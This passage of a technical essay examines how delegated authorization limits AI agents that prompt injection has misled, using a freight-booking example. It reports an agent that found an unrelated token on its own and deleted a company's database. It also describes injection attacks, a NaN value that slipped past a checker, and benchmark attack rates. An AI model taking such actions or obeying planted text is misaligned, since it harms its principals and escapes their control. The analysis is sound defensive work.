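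Zhou and Zhang propose that outside information can inform a decision but cannot grant authority. The notice can be a reason to ask for a wider limit, but someone entitled to widen it has to agree. Progent, for example, requires approval before its policy expands.

B can't tell from a token whether the model chose the right permissions. CAPMAS combines scopes chosen based on meaning with macaroons, so later agents can't widen the permissions the first agent received. But if the model mistakenly included permission to cancel bookings, the macaroon would still be valid and the agent could cancel them.

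To judge such a system, a tester has to count both the necessary calls it wrongly blocks and the unnecessary calls it wrongly allows. The second kind of error is easy to miss because an agent may finish every job without using a dangerous permission it should never have had. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as what the agent did.

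### Authority for one approved task

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, an individual Internet-Draft from July, ties an agent's tokens to a task that a person has approved, which the draft calls a mission. For Ana it would work like this:

1. The agent sends A's authorization server a description of the task, with the goal, the systems it needs and an end date. It can also propose specific permissions.
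2. The server derives a list of permissions from the description and A's policy.
3. Ana reads the list and approves it.
4. The server records the task and the list, with a hash of each. Every token it issues for the task must stay within the list, and it issues no more once the task expires or somebody revokes it.

McGuinness requires the server to show Ana the list itself, because nothing guarantees that it matches the goal. The two differ slightly in the draft's own example, where the goal is to reconcile a quarter's invoices and post adjustments "under $500", but the derived permission's $500 ceiling allows an adjustment of exactly $500. The ceiling applies to each adjustment separately, and the draft leaves running totals to a companion document.

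For open-ended tasks, McGuinness recommends limits that apply whatever the agent finds, such as whose goods it may handle and how much it may spend. Ana could allow route changes for A's goods, up to €1,000 each, until Friday, without listing any ports. That would let the agent respond to the strike, but it would also permit the needless change. The draft includes no check on whether an action serves the task. It has an optional field for stating the purpose, but the server must not use that field to grant or limit anything.

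An attacker's best chance to influence the limits is before Ana approves them. The task description is untrusted input, and a misled agent could ask for too much, so it matters that Ana reads the list. McGuinness also advises using fixed mappings from tasks to permissions instead of letting a model infer them freely. After approval the list can't grow, so the agent has to come back to Ana if it needs something new.

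B can check less than A can. Two authorization servers may derive different lists from the same description, and McGuinness regards this as a matter of local policy. B needs the full list, not just the part about freight, to recompute the hash and confirm that A's server recorded that list as approved. A companion draft covers passing a mission from A to B, but later hops, such as B to C, are future work.

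Hardt's AAuth protocol also has missions, but relies more on judgement during the task. The agent proposes its task in ordinary language. The person server then gives the mission, the history and the justification for a request to a human or an AI, which decides whether to approve it. *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an exploratory draft from April, borrows the idea from a military doctrine in which commanders set an objective and constraints, and units don't ask permission at every step.

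A decision-maker with that much context could tell the strike from the short queue. But if the agent supplies the justification, a forged notice that fools the agent may also fool a decision-maker that doesn't check with the port. B would see the decision but couldn't check the reasoning behind it.

### Limits that depend on risk and reputation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority to the task and to the agent's record. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, it would get permission only when needed and for as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. For example, B might let any known agent request quotes but grant permission for each route change separately.

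The agent's limits can also depend on its record. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold each delegator sets for each kind of task. An agent that delegators trust little would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. B could start an unknown agent at €500 per booking and raise the cap as the agent's owner paid the bills. A could verify the agent's history but might not be able to predict B's threshold.

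An agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy jobs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single score with signed statements from other agents about particular skills. That helps if the other agents are honest and independent.

A more basic weakness is that an agent with a perfect record can still act on a forged notice, and when it does, it will have wider permissions than a newcomer. The record may also describe an earlier model, if A has since replaced the one inside the agent. Tomašev and colleagues want software to cancel an agent's tokens along the whole chain if its reputation suddenly drops or it behaves suspiciously. This can limit the damage only after somebody has noticed the problem.

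The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Who sets the limits | Can B check the choice? | If somebody misleads the agent or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile | an administrator | yes, if A shares the profile | the limits don't change, but they may already be wide |
| Derived by a model | the model, within A's policy | hardly, since a second run may give a different answer | the model may grant too much |
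| Approved task | A's server proposes and Ana approves | partly, by recomputing the hash of the full list | Ana has to notice an excessive list before she approves it |
| Risk and reputation | B, or whoever delegates | the history, but not the threshold | a trusted agent keeps wide limits until somebody notices |

A could combine them by setting a narrower approved task inside a fixed ceiling. The ceiling is worth keeping as a backstop because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement. Neither can separate the justified route change from the needless one, so it makes sense to ask Ana about decisions like that when they arise.

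### The Transaction Authorization Challenge

An agent can simply ask its user for confirmation, but the service it then calls has no evidence of the answer. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft from June, lets the service demand evidence. It is due to expire on 27 December 2026, and DeCock described it in August as early work. Ana's route change would go through ten steps:

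1. The agent asks B's booking system to change the route, using its ordinary token. It also indicates that it can handle a challenge.
2. The booking system decides that this change needs specific approval.
3. It returns a challenge, which is a signed description of the change.
4. The agent passes the challenge, unaltered, to the app through which Ana uses the agent.
5. The app checks the challenge and sends it to the authorization server that the challenge names.
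6. The server checks it too, works out who has to approve the change and asks that person, here Ana.
7. If she approves, the server issues an access token for this change. The app asks for the result every few seconds until it's ready.
8. The app gives the token to the agent.
9. The agent repeats its request with the new token.
10. The booking system checks that the token fits both the challenge and the request, and changes the route.

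The challenge contains a transaction number, the details of the operation, a reason for asking and an expiry time. The new token must have the same transaction number, and the server may narrow the details but not broaden them. In the draft's example, a challenge for a £5,000 payment expires after five minutes, and the resulting token lasts two minutes.

The main advantage is that B describes the change, so the agent can't show Ana a harmless version and then do something else. The app and the server must ignore the agent's description when they decide what to display or approve. Asking Ana to log in again would show that she is present, but not that she agrees to pay €900. If A's rules require her manager's approval, the server can ask the manager instead.

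Some of the safeguards are optional. The server may approve a change under its own policy without asking a person. The token can be a bearer token, although Rosomakho and colleagues recommend proof of possession for high-impact operations. They also recommend that a service accept each such token only once when repeating the operation would do harm.

The procedure is harder for C to use. Agents may relay a challenge through several others, so one from C could reach Ana through B's agent. But the authorization server must recognise the company that issued the challenge, and A's server doesn't recognise C. C must also name a server it trusts, and it has no particular reason to trust A's.

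The service also decides which requests need approval. If B lets outside agents change routes freely, it won't issue a challenge, even if Ana wanted to approve every change.

### An approval requirement that survives delegation

Reece's requirement R10 addresses this by including the need for approval in the delegated authority. Ana's grant could state that every route change needs human approval. Later agents could make this requirement stricter but not remove it, because removing it would widen the permission. A relying party that doesn't recognise the requirement must refuse the action.

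An accountable person has to give the approval, not the acting agent. If the agent works through Ana's own login, it could approve its own requests.

Each approval must apply to one exact action, including its arguments, the thing it affects and the principal. If Ana approves €900 to send container K-208 through Rotterdam, her approval does not cover €1,900 or container K-209. Her approval might say "Rotterdam" while B's system uses the port code NLRTM, so the companies need a fixed rule for matching the two. If the rule is missing or ambiguous, B must refuse the action. B must also be able to verify the approval without contacting A at that moment.

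An approval also works at most once, and Reece's R10 lets the relying party use it up only when it accepts the action. Suppose B's system instead marked Ana's approval as used before comparing the amounts. An attacker who controls the agent could request a change for €901. B would refuse, but Ana's approval would be gone. The attacker could do this each time she approved, and B's log would show only correct refusals. If B runs several copies of its booking system and they lose contact with each other, they must refuse rather than risk accepting the same approval twice.

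The challenge draft meets some of these requirements. Each token covers one described operation, and B can check it. But the requirement for approval comes from B's policy rather than Ana's grant, the approver doesn't have to be human, and making tokens single-use is optional.

### Two implementations

Reece's August draft includes reports from two implementers, and neither has met the requirement that the need for approval travel with the authority:

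| | EMILIA Protocol (July) | OASNT (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fits one exact action | yes | yes |
| Relying party can verify it offline | has the inputs it needs | yes, under stated conditions |
| Works only once | yes | yes |
| Need for approval travels in the chain | partial | no, and not attempted |

EMILIA's format for delegation chains has no place for the requirement yet. OASNT keeps it in the relying party's policy, much as the challenge draft does. Reece suggests that two different designs reached the same limit because current token formats can't express the requirement.

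That is plausible, but two self-reports are weak evidence, especially since OASNT didn't try. Reece also reports an implementation that exercises all ten of the draft's requirements, but gives no details. McGuinness's draft already has rules that would suit an approval requirement. Later tokens must not drop a constraint, and a service built for missions must refuse a request if it can't enforce one. "Needs human approval" could be such a constraint, though it isn't among the five the draft defines. A service that reads only plain scope words would still miss it. So the harder problem may be getting every company in a chain to agree on the constraint and enforce it.

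### What a signed approval shows

Suppose B has a valid approval for the €900 change, signed with Ana's key. Reece distinguishes three things that people might take it to prove:

- **The text:** the signature covers a particular description of the change.
- **The display:** that description actually appeared on a screen.
- **The understanding:** Ana read it and knew what it meant.

A signature can prove the first, but it isn't enough to prove the second. *OASNT* (2026) has the signed token include a hash of the exact bytes shown to the approver. The hash is meaningful only because the same trusted part of the device displays the text and signs it. If separate programs did this, the one displaying the text could show Ana something different from what the other signed. *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026), a June draft, instead has the authorization server sign a record of what Ana saw and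 how she responded.

No signature can prove the third. Ana may tap "approve" without reading, or read every word and not know that the Rotterdam route needs different customs papers. The stated reason can also mislead her. In the challenge draft, B writes that reason, and B's signature shows only that nobody altered it. If B writes "delays expected at Hamburg", Ana may not realise that the delay is only two hours.

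Frequent requests make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues note that long records of an agent's reasoning and constant task switching make it harder for people to catch errors. They also ask how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue. A should therefore require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

McGuinness requires approval screens to keep the agent's own text visibly separate from the permissions the server derived, so that an agent can't disguise one as the other. When a person is approving a single action, the screen should also show the alternative. If it reads "Rotterdam instead of Hamburg, €900 more, arrives Thursday instead of Friday", Ana has a chance to notice that nobody needs the chairs on Thursday.

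## What narrow permissions and a true origin record do not prevent

Suppose that a planted message misleads one of the agents working on Ana's chairs. The case for expecting only limited harm rests on four premises:

1. Each grant is no wider than the one before it.
2. The agent has no other route to the resource.
3. Every enforcement point, meaning every system that should check a request before it takes effect, checks correctly.
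4. The harm possible within the final grant is acceptable.

Therefore a misled agent can do only acceptable harm.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. A usually doesn't see the final grant, because B's agent writes it for C's agent. A can judge only its own first grant, but narrowing makes that judgement apply to later grants too, because if A accepts everything the first grant permits, it can accept any part of it.

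Relying parties can check narrowing better than the other three premises, at least when they receive the whole chain. But narrowing doesn't correct a first grant that was too wide. If A's server issues a token for any of A's containers when Ana needed only one, every later token can be validly narrowed and still cover the wrong container. Niyikiza lists careless or compromised issuers of first tokens among the threats the design doesn't address. Narrowing also applies to each delegation path separately, so the limits of several sub-agents can add up to more than A's total.

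### Another route to the same resource

Ambient authority is power an agent gets from its surroundings rather than by delegation. Suppose Ana's agent holds a token for B that forbids cancelling, but it also works in a browser where Ana is logged in to B's customer website. A misleading email then leads the agent to cancel a booking through the website. B's booking system checked every token correctly, but the ban had no effect because the agent used Ana's login.

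Reece distinguishes correct use of the delegated authority, misuse within its scope, and action by another path. The requirements in Reece's draft apply to the first two cases and assume the third does not happen. A valid chain therefore establishes what the agent presented, but not that the delegation governed the action.

The point came out of a review on an IETF mailing list, and Reece takes the wording from *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), an individual draft from August. Bu says a relying party must not claim that a delegation governed an action unless the enforcement point ties the action to the delegated path, or something independent rules out or accounts for the other paths. Reece adds that a verifier unable to see the other paths should report "indeterminate" for this stronger claim. In a dispute, C could then say that A's chain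 was valid for the €1,800 clearance, but not that the agent had no other way to get it done.

Human approval, too, is reliable only if the agent can't get around it. An agent with Ana's own login could approve its own requests. Either organisation can block such workarounds. A can run the agent in an environment that contains none of Ana's passwords, sessions or keys. B can refuse requests that agents make through ordinary customer logins, but it first has to distinguish them from Ana's own requests, which is hard when the agent operates her browser.

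An agent can find and use credentials that nobody meant it to have. In spring 2026, an agent deleted a company's production database and backups in nine seconds, as Alger reported in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (2026). According to *Claude Didn't Go Rogue, Permissions Did*, an article from the identity security industry group IDSA, the agent used a token created for adding and removing web domains, which it had found in an unrelated file while searching on its own initiative. The token permitted far more than its purpose required. IDSA argues that a narrower scope, a short lifetime or a required approval would have prevented the deletion. That seems right only if the limit had applied to the token the agent found, because limits on the credentials the company meant it to use would have made no difference.

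### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse authority that it is supposed to have. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

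The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. Its authority came from both the user and its own licence, and it had no way to specify which one to use for each file. Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write to every file in that directory, because some users may have a legitimate reason to write there. A list of forbidden names would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

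Hardy's solution is the capability, an object that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write the file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler.

A delegation token can do the same job. Suppose C's clearance agent has standing permission to release any container in C's yard, and B's agent sends it a container number. If C's agent uses its own permission to release that container, anyone who can influence the number can choose which container is released. If it instead acts only under the token that came with the request, and the token permits only K-208, a request for K-209 fails.

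A narrow token prevents the confused deputy problem as long as it identifies exactly one resource and the agent uses no other authority for the job. Niyikiza points out that if a token covers several resources, someone can still steer the agent to the wrong one. For example, an agent with a token for "any of A's containers" can't release Bruno's books but could still release the wrong container of A's chairs.

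An agent that holds tokens for both Ana and Bruno has the same problem as the compiler if its language model chooses which one to attach. Ordinary software should instead attach the token that arrived with the job. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found no framework that applies the capability discipline all the way from the user to the final tool.

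### Enforcement points that check too little

Much of today's agent software doesn't check whether an individual call is allowed unless a developer adds that check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can see, but none checks by default whether the agent may call a tool with particular values. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the agent is allowed to pay that account.

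Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed it against a simulated shop. ScopeGate, a checker Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list the operator had set. The list must come from a source the model can't write to, since text that corrupts the call could otherwise corrupt the list too.

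An enforcement point can look correct and still fail on a value that nobody thought of. ScopeGate let through none of 48 prepared evasions, and none of 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal. But the prepared evasions had exposed a flaw in an earlier version. Its rule refused amounts greater than the ceiling, so it accepted NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which every comparison comes out false. The fix was to accept only finite amounts between zero and the ceiling.

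The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and many public MCP servers have missing or flawed authentication. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) report in *Delegation Without Trust* that *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covered 7,973 live servers. Over 40% offered tools with no authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers that the study tested had at least one flaw.

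A check's location also limits what it can catch. Surapani and colleagues observe that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one close to the resource. A guard beside Ana's agent can use the fact that the job is to move chairs to Hamburg, while B's booking system receives only a token and a request. Because A and B are separate companies, A also can't inspect B's enforcement point, although A may bear the consequences of its mistakes.

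### Harm done with permitted calls

Niyikiza acknowledges that even with perfect enforcement, a misled agent can make any call the final grant permits, in any order and any number of times.

In the simplest case, an agent repeats an action it is allowed to take. If Ana's agent may change a route for up to €1,000, it can switch the chairs from Hamburg to Rotterdam for €900, switch them back for another €900, and keep going. An agent can also make a single bad choice, such as booking a lorry for the wrong week.

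Harm from combining permissions is harder to foresee. Suppose an agent can use one tool to look up what each container holds and another to look up where lorries park overnight. A dispatcher needs both, and neither answer is very sensitive alone, but a thief with both would know where to go. Or the agent may be allowed to read A's customer list and also to write free-text delivery instructions to a carrier. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send the list out of the company.

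Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where someone combines the answers to several permitted queries to learn about one person. They add that the old defences don't carry over well, because an agent draws on many different sources and combines them in ordinary language. They list limiting such combinations among the field's main unresolved problems.

Every sequence of calls in C(T), the set of calls that token T permits, has to be acceptable, not just each call on its own. A token that permits only 20 different calls allows about ten trillion sequences of ten calls. Nobody can review them all, so whoever accepts the risk has to reason about the worst outcomes, such as the most money the agent could spend and the most sensitive data it could disclose. A and B may also disagree about which outcomes are acceptable. For example, a wasted €900 may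 be acceptable to B, which earns the money, but not to A.

### A correct record of a misled agent

The origin record offers limited protection against prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the text instead of its principal. The agent is still the one A registered, with its own key and a genuine grant from Ana, so if planted text leads it to send the chairs to the wrong address, every entry in the chain is still true.

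Surapani and colleagues explain this with two graphs. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where information came from and where it went. A delegation chain records the first graph but not the email that prompted the call, which belongs to the second.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the weakness comes from the basic way language models work. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a news site, adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. That is true inside the model, which reads everything as one text, but a token for a single container still prevents the release of any other because that limit is enforced outside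 the model.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better filtering can't fully prevent prompt injection, because a misleading message need not contain a suspicious instruction. It may just claim that the department head has approved a refund. The agent should act on that claim only if it is true, but the true and false messages can be identical. A fixed rule that blocks all such claims also blocks true ones, while a rule that allows them lets in false ones.

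One test used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act, and the other made a neutral request. Two commercial-style filters that saw only the emails barely distinguished them, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The user had asked the assistant only to summarise the mail, yet Llama 3.3 replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of the neutral ones. A version of the model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88% and 85% respectively. These are older models, and the high reply rates for neutral emails suggest that the errors came as much from misinterpreting the limits of the task as from accepting the false claims.

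The argument is informal and assumes the agent cannot check the claim. A signed approval from the department head would resolve that case, and software could verify it without relying on the model. But agents act on a lot of unsigned information, and even a signed statement can be false.

### The broker in *Delegation Without Trust*

Two experiments from 2026 tested how well permissions enforced outside the model contain a misled agent. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces. They built a default runtime in which the main agent gets one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to sub-agents. The agent decides by its own reasoning what is allowed. They compared this runtime with a broker, a separate program that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each step, ties it to the receiving program and checks every call.

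| Threat | Default runtime | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone manipulates an agent into misusing its authority | succeeds | blocked |
| Someone steals a token and uses it elsewhere | succeeds | blocked |
| Planted text leads an agent to use permissions its task doesn't need | succeeds | blocked |
| Someone takes over a sub-agent that holds too much authority | succeeds | blocked |

Dantuluri and Sundi built the default runtime without any of the protections they were testing, so its result was close to certain in advance. They also examined three existing frameworks, running LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found that none of the three confines an agent by default. The MCP specification gave partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other threats.

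The broker withstood 11 further attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions with the broad token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The more useful finding is that the second figure, which is the size of the delegated task, would stay the same if the company added thousands of tools, while the first would grow. An attacker can still use the actions within the task, so the claim to block manipulation can cover only actions outside it, although Dantuluri and Sundi define the threat as any unintended use of legitimate authority.

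Theft protection also had a condition. A stolen token did work when the attacker could present the victim program's identity as well.

The tests didn't involve a language model, and the actions were invented pairs of tools and resources. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. The experiment didn't cross an organisational boundary. The same secret key was used to make and check every token, so A, B and C would all have to rely on whoever held it.

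### AGENTCAP

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, tested a similar idea with real models on public benchmarks. In their design, the agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine checks the proposal against written rules. If the proposal passes, the engine issues a signed token, which may last only 30 seconds, for that action and resource. A gateway checks the token and forwards the call.

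AGENTCAP also checks where important values came from, which blocks some misuse of granted permissions. Suppose an agent may make payments, and a planted transaction record contains an instruction to pay a stranger. The engine refuses the payment because the recipient's name appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted. If the user had named the same recipient, the payment would go through.

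Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran all 949 attacked cases of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, and 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent. They compared each model with and without AGENTCAP:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with | User's task completed despite the attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
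| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent, which has a model write rules for each task, stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP. But the agent completed only 59.6% of the tasks under attack, often because Progent's rules didn't cover a legitimate value. With no attack under way, AGENTCAP reduced the share of completed tasks by 2 to 7 percentage points.

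Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to change what the agent told its user, which a check on tool calls can't catch. In others, the policy didn't protect the value that the attacker changed, or didn't mark its source as untrusted. The zeros for GPT-5.4 are impressive, but each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence. The researchers fixed the policies before testing, but they could see the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote them. A company whose agent receives new kinds of task every week would have less information to write its policies from.

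AGENTCAP wasn't tested across an organisational boundary either. It rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, but the tests were small prepared scenarios under one policy engine. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work. A and B would have to agree on which sources to trust, which is hard when B can gain from what A believes.

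Both experiments also assume that every call passes through the checker and that the checker works. They therefore support using narrow permissions when the second and third premises hold, but do not show that those premises hold in practice.

### Why limits are still worthwhile

A misled agent can still do harm within narrow permissions, but they limit how much. An agent with Ana's login could spend €20,000 and cancel any of her bookings, while one with the token for customs clearance can spend up to €2,000 at a time, on one container, for 40 minutes. These limits apply however the agent was misled, including by kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet.

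Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC also recommends reducing the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

Other measures can reduce what remains inside the grant:

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves |
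|---|---|---|
| Limits on the number of calls and the total spent | stops costly repetition | one bad call |
| Tracking where data came from and where it may go | stops private data from reaching outsiders, and planted values from reaching sensitive calls | false information from a trusted source |
| Training models to resist planted text | fewer bad calls for the other checks to catch | no guarantee for any single call |
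| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | can cut an agent off early | whatever the agent did before that |

Better models help. In a companion test that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60% of attacks, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models, though some flagships did badly. Surapani and colleagues treat training as a first filter and want a separate system to make the final decision, because a trained model behaves well only with some probability and its behaviour leaves no record of a policy decision.

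Monitoring can give attackers a way to disable an agent. AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal call. With the default settings, the agent loses permission to change anything after two such calls in a row and loses all its permissions after three. This stops an agent that keeps testing its limits, but it also lets anyone who can plant text that provokes three refusals in a row stop Ana's shipment. An agent that does harm using only permitted calls may never lower its score.

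Human approval adds judgement that these measures lack, but it takes up someone's attention. For a freight booking, limits on spending and on the number of route changes are probably enough, since A can absorb the loss of a few hundred euros. If a single permitted call could release a dangerous cargo to a stranger, A should leave that call out of the agent's grant.
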